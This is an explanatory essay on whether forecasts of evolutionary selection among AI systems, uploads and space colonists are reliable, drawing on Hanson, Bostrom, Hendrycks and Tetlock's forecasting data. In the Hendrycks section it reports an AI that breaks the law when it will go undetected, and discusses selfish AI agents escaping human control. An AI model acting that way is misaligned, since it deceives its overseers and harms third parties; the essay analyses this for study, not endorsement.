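# Are forecasts of evolutionary selection in the far future reliable enough to act on?

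## What the forecasts say about selection in the far future

Forecasts of evolutionary selection in the far future are predictions about which kinds of beings, machines or civilisations will be common thousands to billions of years from now. Forecasters base these predictions on competition between agents that can copy themselves. If the copies differ in ways that affect how fast they spread, the fastest spreaders will eventually make up most of the population, whether or not anyone wants that. The agents might be artificial intelligence (AI) systems, minds that run as software on computers, or colonies moving from star to star.

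Most of these forecasts are gloomy. Enjoyment, kindness and perhaps consciousness take time and energy, and an agent without them can use that time and energy to make more copies of itself. Some writers conclude that people should act now, for example by setting up institutions strong enough to restrain such competition before it starts. Whether the forecasts support that conclusion depends first on what they predict.

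### Selection without biology

Selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). As long as all three hold, the population will evolve.

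The principles don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so offspring could resemble their parents because of genes or teaching. They also don't require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in a flask with more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the population.

One of Lewontin's examples of selection involves only molecules. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed a copying enzyme with the chemical building blocks of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information much as DNA does, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme sometimes made mistakes, and under some conditions a mistaken copy replicated faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture. One such variant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the original type doubled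 every 4.1 minutes and the resistant variant every 2.0, so from equal numbers the variant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one in about forty minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Which type wins depends on the environment, so it is hard to predict the winner in an environment that does not exist yet.

Later writers have corrected the wording of the principles. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that parents need not pass on their fitness for a population to evolve. If tall individuals have more children in one generation and height runs in families, the population gets taller, even if height has no effect on the number of children after that. Copying need not be exact either, as long as parents and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations.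 The speed of reproduction also matters. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into exactly two, but type A does so faster than type B. If A takes one day and B takes two, then after ten days A has multiplied about a thousandfold and B only thirty-two-fold. This case is probably the most relevant to software, which a computer can copy in seconds.

Darwin made generalisations about actual species. Lewontin's later summary, according to *Evolution and Natural Selection*, works best as a conditional statement: if a population has variation, heredity and differential reproduction, it will change. This doesn't establish whether AI systems or star colonies a million years from now will meet the three conditions, or what they will change into, so forecasters have to supply both answers themselves.

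### Hanson's race for the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) wanted to improve on astronomers' guesses about how alien civilisations behave. Some astronomers thought that advanced civilisations would fill every niche, others that they would outgrow expansion, and neither side had much of a model. Hanson conceded that modelling interstellar colonisation may look hopeless, since nobody knows the colonists' technology or preferences, but he used selection to infer the preferences. Whatever the colonists wanted at the start, after enough time those at the frontier will be the ones whose preferences keep them there. This is an end-state forecast, meaning a forecast of where a process settles, made without predicting its path.

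In the model, small craft called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, grow a colony there, and launch more seeds. The number of new seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources the colony has gathered by launch time, C is the cost of one more seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. Suppose a colony waits until it can afford 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred survives. Then G is 10. A colony that launches as soon as it can afford 100 seeds has a G of only 1, but its descendants set off earlier and get ahead. At the very front every star is still free, so the hasty lineage keeps its place there, while the patient one increasingly arrives to find the good stars occupied. As long as G at the front is above 1, some lineage can trade a little growth for a little speed and pull ahead. The trade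 stops paying only when G falls to 1, since any faster lineage would die out.

At a stable frontier, an average of one seed per colony survives to found another colony. The rest of the colony's growth is lost in flight. Hanson also calculates how such colonists would trade numbers for sturdiness. If the risk of destruction is constant along the way, they would value a trillion plain seeds the same as a million that can penetrate twice as far.

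The model also applies far behind the frontier, where most of the colonised universe will lie. Colonists who fall behind descend from frontier colonists, and if they keep their ancestors' preferences, they will hurry to catch up instead of staying to build a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists use up what supports fast growth and may leave large amounts of matter and starlight behind. He uses this to explain how such a wave could already have passed through our region and left it looking empty. He also derives signs that astronomers might look for, such as a wall of colonising activity at some distance. This makes the model easier to check against evidence than most far-future forecasts, but only if an alien wave exists.

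Hanson's forecast makes substantial assumptions. Colonists' values must vary or mutate enough, colonies must be free to act on those values, property rights in unclaimed stars must be unenforceable, and the colonisation wave must have run long enough for selection to work. Hanson leaves three possibilities for further study: slower waves with other preferences, coordination among colonies, and drift in the values of those left behind. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts his short hops, which give selection many generations to act on, with long-range colonisation, which gives it few. Internal competition might then lead to different strategies. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says our descendants' character depends on how strongly they coordinate their behavior during a crucial era. Some might strip their surroundings as fast as they can, and others might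 aim at sustainable development.

### Bostrom's workers without leisure

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered competition in an economy rather than in space. He imagined a world of uploads, human minds that run as software and can multiply as fast as someone can supply computers. He described two ways such a world could go wrong even as it kept growing richer and more complex.

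In one forecast, uploaded minds outsource their mental skills. An upload that is poor at arithmetic buys an arithmetic module, then modules for other skills, because they work better than its own faculties. Minds that rely on their own faculties lose customers to those that buy modules. Eventually there may be enormous economic activity and no thinker left who is conscious of any of it.

In the other story the workers may still be conscious, but they have no fun. Humour, music, love and play take up a large part of human life, and on Bostrom's account people enjoy them because they once helped our ancestors reproduce, in some cases by showing off health or talent to potential mates. These activities may not always help reproduction. If minds must do repetitive work without a break to earn enough for another copy, those that do so will multiply, and those that spend part of their income on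 what they enjoy will become a shrinking fraction of the population.

Bostrom presented these as possibilities to take seriously and did not claim that either would happen. He also held that under certain conditions, preventing them would require a globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of agents prosper, since a single country or firm that held back would shrink relative to the rest.

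### Hendrycks's two premises

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to the coming decades, though the loss of human control that Hendrycks fears would reach as far into the future as anything in Hanson. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition among companies and militaries weakens safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

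He uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has any selfish intent. His examples from nature include lions that kill the cubs of rival males. In his AI example, one firm tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI acts like the first on most days, but it can also break the law when doing so would be profitable and go undetected. Over time it earns more, and other firms copy it.

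Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. Variation exists because different users want different agents. Heredity, which he calls retention, exists because developers adapt earlier systems or train new ones with the same methods and data. Fitness differs because people adopt and imitate some systems more than others. He stresses that the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations, does not refer to genes. His example is web browsers. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer disappeared, and Microsoft now builds on the same technology as Chrome. He adds that selection depends on the number of generations, not years, and that AI systems that design their successors could pass through a great many generations in a human lifetime.

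This argument supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Browsers met the three conditions for evolution, and support for video and tabbed browsing spread because users chose them. Meeting the conditions doesn't determine which traits win, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise about selfishness. In a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders may prefer docile animals. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle and thwart selection.

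### Strategy-stealing and locust-like values

These scenarios conflate two situations that call for different remedies. In one, nobody likes the race. Two civilisations compete for the same galaxies, and each wants to use them afterwards. Both would rather travel more slowly and waste less on the way, but neither dares to slow down alone. As in an arms race, every party would be better off under a treaty. The difficulty is trusting one another to keep it, and better technology might make promises easier to verify.

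The other situation arises when one party does not want to stop. The strategy-stealing assumption, a phrase from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, helps explain why this case is special. It says roughly that agents with good values have no built-in competitive disadvantage, because they can adopt whatever strategy their rivals use. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives can save, invest, build probes and arm themselves in the same way as an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips, and the two differ only in what they make at the end. If the assumption holds, competition itself does not push towards paperclips, and how much each side ends up with depends mainly on what it had at the start.

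Locust-like values would break the assumption. An agent with such values wants growth for its own sake, so it would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Agents that want happy lives or paperclips cannot do the same without destroying the material they need. The paperclip maker has a reason to sign a treaty to slow the race, since that would leave it more metal, but the locust has no use for anything the treaty would save. The remaining option is to keep such agents from arising or growing powerful, which may take a degree of central control with serious dangers of its own.

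Locusts are the extreme case. An agent that refuses to lie is at a disadvantage against one that lies when lying helps it, as in Hendrycks's example of the two AIs. An agent that has to protect fragile biological humans is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. An agent that does not care what its descendants value doesn't need to use resources to keep their values stable.

The distinction changes how the older scenarios look. Hanson's frontier colonists are locusts, because selection turned a population with mixed aims into one that mainly values what keeps it at the leading edge. Bostrom's case is less clear. A mind that loves music could work as hard as the joyless minds around it for a thousand years, put off all its music until the competition is over, and lose nothing. His forecast therefore depends on postponement failing for some reason. Perhaps the competition never ends, or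 minds that postpone enjoyment for long enough stop wanting it. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the three conditions.

It is also uncertain how large an advantage the locusts would have. If burning a galaxy gives only a tiny gain in speed and settlers can easily defend what they hold, more patient civilisations could keep a good part of the universe. Nobody knows whether attack or defence has the advantage in interstellar conflict.

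### Four claims in one forecast

A forecast meant to guide action today contains four claims, and people who find one of them convincing easily accept the others too. The table shows how the claims apply to Bostrom's world of joyless workers.

| Claim | General form | In Bostrom's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Competition among varied, copying agents will go on for a very long time | Software minds keep competing for resources, with no one able to stop them |
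| Direction | That competition will favour particular traits | Minds that work without pause outmultiply minds that enjoy themselves |
| Value | The outcome would be much worse (or better) than the alternatives | A world of such workers is far worse than one with leisure and love in it |
| Leverage | Something done now would predictably change the outcome | A policy begun in this century would still shape which minds multiply |

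Each claim can be true while another is false. Suppose competition continues for a million years, but minds that enjoy themselves turn out to be better workers. Then the continuation claim is true and the direction claim is false. Now suppose that joyless minds do multiply faster, but after two centuries governments agree to license all copying and manage to enforce it. Then the direction claim was right about what competition favours, but the continuation claim was wrong, because lock-in, a state in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time, ended selection on them.

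The value claim can fail even if competition lasts and favours the tireless. Their lives might be rich in ways that people today would not recognise from the outside. Even locust-like space colonisers would have to be clever enough to build spacecraft and outwit rivals, and whether that much intelligence brings consciousness is an open question. Bostrom also distinguishes between being outcompeted to extinction and being outcompeted only as a share of the population. Minds that love music could fall to a thousandth of the population and still outnumber all the humans who have ever lived.

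Leverage, the claim that action today can lastingly change the outcome, is the easiest claim to separate from the others. The whole scenario might be true, and terrible, while a law passed today lapses in five hundred years and the competition resumes. Conversely, a treaty signed now might permanently settle which minds may copy themselves, but if the possible futures are about equally good, the value claim is false and the leverage matters little.

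The case for acting needs all four claims to be true, which makes it less probable than people tend to expect. Someone who gives the continuation claim a 70% chance, and each further claim a 70% chance given the earlier ones, should give the whole case about 24%. Existing work also covers the four claims unevenly. Hanson assumes continuation in his model, argues about direction, and makes little judgement of whether the result is bad. Hendrycks argues for both continuation and direction and proposes remedies, but over decades, where leverage is much easier to believe in than it is over a million years.

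The objection to all of these forecasts is that they rely on simple models of agents nobody has ever observed, and cover periods too long for anyone to check the results. On this view, nobody should change a decision today because of them.

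## The objection, and how accurate long-range forecasts have been

The objection is easier to examine as an argument with numbered premises.

1. The forecasts come from models that nobody has tested.
2. No feedback will arrive in time to correct them.
3. Forecasts become less accurate as the period they cover gets longer.
4. Only reliable forecasts should guide costly choices.

So forecasts of selection in the far future should not guide costly choices.

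Accuracy could fall with distance and still be good enough to act on, so the argument depends on how far it falls. The word "costly" also means that the argument doesn't rule out cheap precautions. And the argument applies equally to optimistic forecasts, such as the forecast that competition will die down by itself, so someone who accepts it has no grounds for either acting on Bostrom's scenario or feeling safe.

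Different evidence bears on each premise. Researchers have published formal models of selection among AI systems since 2023, and biologists have checked predictions about evolution in populations they can watch, so the models may be better tested than the objection assumes. If AI systems now in use already show some of the traits that forecasters describe, that would be a kind of early feedback. The premise about distance depends on the track record of long-range forecasting and on washing out, which happens when an action's effects fade until they make no predictable difference. We can test the premise about costly choices against everyday decisions, but it also depends on what rule people should follow when a probability is very small.

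### Cowen's request for a model

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments when the subject needed a formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, and Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not applied them to AI before drawing such extreme conclusions. According to Cowen, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

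Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. One is that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some buyers may want a ruthless assistant, but Cowen did not, and he doubted that everyone else does.

The other assumption is that people can write contracts with AI systems, as employers do with staff whose effort is hard to observe. If an agent that doesn't mind risk pays its owner a fixed fee and keeps the rest of its earnings, it gets the full benefit of any extra effort and has no reason to slack. An agent that dislikes risk will want its owner to bear some of it, and will then work somewhat less hard. Cowen added that if AI systems did no work under such contracts, people might stop investing in them, and selection would then disfavor systems that shirk.

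These points count against the direction claim, much as Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication does, but they don't refute Hendrycks. In his example, an AI that breaks the law without getting caught pleases its employer and harms other people. A model with Cowen's assumptions would also need to include what buyers cannot see and what they have no reason to care about. Cowen also limited both assumptions to an early period, so we can infer little from them about a world in which people no longer decide which systems get copied.

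A formal model would help because its author has to state each assumption, and a reader can then change one and see what happens. But a formal model can be just as untested as a verbal argument. Hanson's account of the colonisation frontier has equations, for example, and nobody has observed a star colony to test them against. Cowen's complaint is therefore narrower than the first premise, and theorists could answer it without making the forecasts easier to check.

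### What "reliable" means

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone isn't worth much. If 12 countries out of 100 will build nuclear weapons, a forecaster who gives every country a 12% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show that Pakistan is more likely to build them than Iceland. Telling likely cases from unlikely ones is a separate skill, which forecasting researchers call discrimination or resolution.

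The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, reflects both. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster who gives every country 12% averages 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11, so a forecaster with any ability to discriminate should score lower.

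Both skills show up only over many forecasts. A single prediction about the year one million cannot be well or badly calibrated, so we have to judge its reliability by the record of similar predictions, and it isn't obvious which predictions are similar. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe an old dispute over whether unique events can have probabilities at all. Mill and Keynes were among the sceptics. Others reply that every event is unique in some way and that the answer depends on the reference class, the group of events with which a forecaster compares it. Hanson's forecast could be grouped with predictions about space travel, or with predictions about which of two copying types will outnumber the other. In the second class, anyone can work out the winner if the doubling times stay the same.

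Forecasting a state of the world is also different from forecasting the effect of an action. The economist David Rhys Bernard points out in a Manifund funding proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, that most research on forecasting covers states, while people who want to improve the world need to know what difference their action would make. The continuation and direction claims are about states, and the leverage claim is about an effect. A government could be certain that joyless minds will multiply and still not know whether a law passed today would slow them down. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same point to policymakers about much nearer events in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*: a decision-maker who knows that something has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a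 particular course of action would change that chance.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

We can check whether forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they are made by collecting old ones and seeing how they turned out. Muehlhauser (2019) tried this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which counts ten or more years ahead as long-range. He looked for earlier evaluations and commissioned a new one, but found it difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

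Vague wording is one reason some old forecasts are hard to check. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check. But in 1964 forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast would be. They also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a good chess program should count.

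Even a precise forecast is hard to check if nobody recorded the right figures. One 1967 forecast was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the actual number that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Few studies included a simple method for comparison, such as extending the existing trend, and without one an easy forecast can look skilful. The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since often nobody had a concrete plan to check the results.

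Forecasts of far-future selection have several of these faults. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, but he gives no date, and there is no agreed way to measure influence. Bostrom describes possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Hanson's model is the easiest to score because it implies that colonies at a stable frontier average one surviving seed each, which an observer could in principle count.

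The philosopher Christian Tarsney draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the record. In *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, he says that it is very hard to find accurate, non-trivial predictions made more than a century ahead, and fairly easy to find failures, for instance in forecasts of scientific progress. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* says it is harder still to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their own choices over such a period. The difficulties Muehlhauser describes weaken this inference a little, because if hardly anyone wrote down a checkable prediction for a century ahead, successes would be scarce even if accurate predictions were possible. But they give no positive reason to trust such predictions.

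### Nuclear weapons and national borders

The best evidence about forecasts of more than ten years comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He once wrote, as Muehlhauser quotes him, that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". But he had collected 25-year forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score them.

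Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, compared specialists with educated non-specialists. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 cases in which a border might change, through secession or a dispute with a neighbour. They spent about a minute on each country.

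Tetlock's team chose questions on which forecasters had a fair chance. Borders and nuclear status change slowly, but often enough that "nothing will change" is sometimes wrong. The table shows average Brier scores. The "Average rate" column gives the score for assigning every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change happened. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in advance.

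| Question | Years ahead | Changes that happened | Average rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

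The nuclear specialists did well in their 25-year forecasts, giving an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage on borders, where both groups gave about 40% to the borders that changed and 14% to those that didn't.

Error grew with distance in every group, which is consistent with the objection. It grew partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, and it is easy to score well on things that almost never happen. Comparing the forecasters' error with the error in the average-rate column allows for this. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower at ten years and only about a tenth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was about two-thirds lower at ten years and still lower by half at 25. These fractions are rough because they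 come from rounded scores, but the border forecasters clearly lost skill much faster than the nuclear specialists.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because building a bomb depends on nuclear engineering, which rests on well-defined principles, while no comparable science explains why countries break apart. Far-future selection seems to involve both kinds of question. We can calculate how fast a population grows at a given doubling time, but predicting whether governments will agree to restrict copying is much more like predicting secession.

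The researchers also extended their fitted curves beyond the data. On these curves, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50% shortly after 50 years, while nuclear specialists still beat that strategy after a century. Beating it is a weak test of skill, though, because someone who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and always said "no change" on the nuclear questions would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, far better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

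The nuclear result also rests on only three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Since the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both 1988 and 1997, those two account for four of the five cases that came true within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they made accurate forecasts more likely by asking easy questions about a calm period of history.

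Their questions about nuclear war show how much a good score can depend on luck. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear war over the next ten years at 5%, and the non-specialists put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out before 2007. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' expertise made little difference to their forecast for the century.

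AI forecasters don't yet have even this much of a record. Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks forecasts that have come due, so nobody can measure its calibration. They also report that, in surveys a year apart, the median date experts gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and their median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Neither date has arrived, so the earlier forecasts can't be counted as wrong. But rewording the same question can also move the estimates by ten to fifteen years, so forecasts of AI in the coming decades depend heavily on how and when experts are asked.

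### Forecasting what an action will do

Bernard tested long-run forecasts of effects without waiting for decades. He used seven randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a programme. Forecasters saw the early results, typically from two years after the start, and predicted the results at five to ten years. Bernard was due to receive the later results soon, but the forecasters had no way of knowing them.

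Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people. According to Bernard's summary on Manifund, every group was overconfident and poorly calibrated, though the experienced forecasters were less so. The experienced forecasters were no better than the academics at predicting the most likely effect, but they gave better ranges around it. Bernard had been 75% sure that he could recruit thirty experienced forecasters if funded. He received the funding but recruited fewer than thirty, and later said he had been significantly overconfident.

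*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied forecasts from 100 research projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. If these tendencies hold for larger questions, people who are sure that a reform today will shape the distant future are probably overestimating what it will do.

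Bernard and Vivalt also addressed the far future directly in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to the chapter, summarises their view that forecasts decades or centuries ahead face many difficulties, including incomplete data and processes in which small causes can have disproportionate effects.

A long-run estimate may be much larger than a short-run one but also much less certain, and its size doesn't automatically make up for its larger error. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* uses data from trials in developing countries to study how uncertainty grows for effects between one and twenty years ahead. Suppose someone starts out expecting an effect near zero, give or take 1. Under the usual assumption of bell-shaped errors, a short-run estimate of 2, give or take 1, should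 move her to about 1, while a long-run estimate of 10, give or take 5, should move her only to about 0.4. She might reasonably start with a wider range of possible long-run effects, which would give the large estimate more weight, but she would have to defend that starting point separately.

All of this evidence depends on trials that have a comparison group, which humanity lacks. An observer a million years from now could settle the direction claim by seeing whether joyless workers had taken over. She would have to rely on a model to judge the leverage claim, because she could not see what would have happened if people in the twenty-first century had passed a different law.

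### From decades to millions of years

A million years is 40,000 times as long as twenty-five years, so even a much better record than Tetlock's would be weak evidence for or against the reliability of forecasts over such a long period.

Rare changes hardly show up in a short forecasting record but can determine what happens over a long period. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which adds up to a 63% chance over a century if the years are independent. The same arithmetic applies to changes that would end competition. Suppose there is a one in ten thousand chance each year that some authority permanently takes control of all copying. Over 25 years the chance is about 0.25%, so failing to consider it would almost certainly not make a forecast wrong. Over a million years it is practically certain to happen. Forecasters are not very good at this kind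 of reasoning even over decades, and most of those in Tetlock's study raised their estimates too little as the period got longer.

A process can also be easier to forecast over long periods than over short ones. Physicists predict events on the scale of the universe over billions of years, while small errors in a weather simulation spoil the forecast within weeks. Godfrey-Smith's two types, one doubling every day and the other every two days, are a closer comparison. If both start in equal numbers, the faster type makes up about two-thirds of the population after two days and 97% after ten. A forecaster who knows only which type is faster predicts the population's makeup more accurately the further ahead she looks. So an end-state forecast such as Hanson's can make sense even if nobody can predict the next century.

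The advantage disappears if conditions change, as the case of Spiegelman's RNA showed. Forecasting selection in the far future therefore requires knowing which conditions will last, and forecasters can't learn that from past forecasts about borders or bombs. Those forecasts do give them a reason to distrust their own confidence, since overconfidence appears even over much shorter periods.

Feedback could in principle improve forecasts. Five-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, according to the American Economic Association. Weather forecasters learn every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, and they adjust. Forecasters of the year one million can't do this. They can only test parts of their reasoning on things that happen sooner, such as which AI systems people copy now. A forecast over decades, like Hendrycks's, is less affected by this problem,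 because some results should arrive while people can still respond.

### Acting on a poor forecast

The last premise is the easiest to test, because people act on poor forecasts all the time. Tetlock and colleagues mention engineers who assess houses on steep hillsides. An engineer cannot predict when a house will slide, but she can estimate how much the risk depends on the steepness of the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundation.

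Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and anchoring it to the rock costs $10,000. If the anchors would certainly save the house, they are worth buying when the chance of a slide is above 2.5%. The engineer puts the chance over the next thirty years between 3% and 15% and can't narrow it down. This is a poor forecast by most standards, since she can't name a year and her highest figure is five times her lowest. But every figure in her range favours buying the anchors, so the owner should buy them.

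Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners similarly prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, choosing scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. They recommend that governments treat AI forecasts the same way, with clear triggers for reconsidering their plans. The premise that only reliable forecasts should guide costly choices is therefore false as it stands.

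The owner's decision is easy partly because engineers have anchored many houses and know that anchors hold a house in place. If nobody had ever tried an anchor, and drilling into the slope were as likely to start a landslide as to prevent one, even a 15% chance of a slide would give the owner no reason to drill.

Many proposals about far-future selection are closer to this second case. A global authority strong enough to stop harmful copying might prevent Bostrom's world of joyless workers, or it might fall into the wrong hands and preserve something worse. Knowing the probability of the joyless world more exactly would not help us judge which of these outcomes is more likely.

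The example doesn't refute a weaker premise, that a costly choice needs a forecast good enough to show which option is better. A rough forecast can meet that standard if every plausible figure favours the same option. Anyone who wants to act on far-future selection therefore has to know which traits competition will favour and whether the proposed remedy would work against them.

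## What evolutionary theory does and does not predict

A defender of forecasts about far-future selection can argue that we don't need to foresee the wars, inventions and treaties of the next million years, because whatever spreads best will end up common after almost any sequence of events. Similarly, we can predict that a cup of hot coffee will be cold in an hour without knowing where any particular molecule will be. If this argument is right, the poor record of forecasts about borders and scientific progress matters less than it seems to, because those forecasts were about particular events rather than an end state.

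The coffee forecast is reliable because heat flows from hot to cold and we know the temperature of the room. Evolutionary theory has a rough counterpart to the flow of heat, since under certain conditions the average fitness of a population (the number of copies its members leave) can only rise. Theorists worked out these conditions for organisms long ago, and in 2026 some began to do the same for populations of AI systems. But the theory has no counterpart to the temperature of the room, which tells us where the coffee will end up.

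### How fast a small advantage takes over

Suppose that two types of agent copy themselves, and that type A leaves 1% more copies than type B in every generation. If each B leaves w copies, each A leaves 1.01 × w. The odds of A, meaning the number of A's for each B, therefore grow by a factor of 1.01 per generation. For an advantage of s instead of 1%,

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)^t.

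The number w has dropped out. A boom that doubles both types or a famine that halves both leaves the odds unchanged, so a forecaster can predict the result without tracking events that affect the two types equally.

If A starts as one in a million, it reaches half the population when 1.01^t reaches a million. That takes ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations.

| Advantage per generation | Generations from one in a million to half |
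|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 |
| 1% | 1,390 |
| 10% | 145 |

A type's initial share of the population affects how long it takes to spread much less than the size of its advantage does. With a 1% advantage, a type that starts as one in a billion needs about 2,080 generations, only about 50% more than 1,390. At 25 years per generation, 1,390 generations take about 35,000 years, and if software goes through a generation a day, they take less than four years, so a million years is more than enough in both cases.

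The formula leaves out luck, which matters while a type is very rare. If the number of copies varies at random from one agent to the next, a single newcomer with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of founding a lasting line. But a type that keeps arising will usually establish itself within about fifty attempts, and over long periods it can arise many more times than that.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

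Most of the traits in the forecasts come in degrees. The Price equation, which George Price derived around 1970, covers any trait to which one can attach a number. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version that one can write as

change in the average of z = Cov(f / F, z) + E(z′ − z).

Here z is an agent's trait, f is its fitness, F is the average fitness in the population, and z′ is the average trait of the agent's copies. The first term is a covariance, which is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term is the average difference in the trait between copies and parents, with each parent counted in proportion to the copies it leaves.

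For example, in Bostrom's world of software minds, let z be the hours out of every hundred that a mind spends on music. Half the minds spend 20 hours and half spend none, so the average is 10. The musical minds earn less and leave 8 copies for every 10 the others leave. If every copy behaves exactly like its parent, the next generation averages 8 × 20 / 18 hours, or about 8.9, so the first term is about −1.1.

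Now suppose the copies of joyless minds take up music for 2 hours on average. These copies make up 10/18 of the new generation, so the second term is about +1.1, and the average stays at 10 hours even though music reduces the number of copies a mind makes. If they took up music for 3 hours, the average would rise.

The Price equation is true of every population because it only splits a change in a trait's average into two parts. For the same reason, it can't be used alone to predict which traits will spread. A forecaster has to find out separately how the trait affects copying and how copies differ from their parents. The equation applies just as well to AI systems that are becoming less selfish as to the selfish ones that Hendrycks expects.

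Fisher's theorem, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, follows if we let the trait z be fitness itself and assume that copies have the same fitness as their parents. The second term is then zero, and

change in average fitness = Var(f) / F.

Var is the variance, which measures how much fitness differs among agents. A variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls. It rises until every agent has the highest fitness found in the original population. If half the agents have fitness 0.8 and half have 1.0, the average is 0.9 and the variance is 0.01, so the average rises by about 0.011 in one generation.

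This result is the closest evolutionary theory comes to the flow of heat, and it depends on each type having a fixed fitness, regardless of which other types are present. Suppose agents leave three copies each if they all cooperate and one copy each if they all exploit one another. An exploiter among cooperators leaves four, and a cooperator among exploiters leaves none. Exploiters do better in every mixture, so they take over, and average fitness falls from three to one. The colonists who waste most of their growth racing for the stars are in a similar position.

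### When copies differ from their parents

Copying errors can cancel an advantage. Suppose a share u of A's copies turn into B in each generation, and no copies of B turn into A. While A is rare, its odds multiply by (1 + s)(1 − u) per generation, so A spreads only if that product exceeds 1. With a 1% advantage, u must be below 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.99%.

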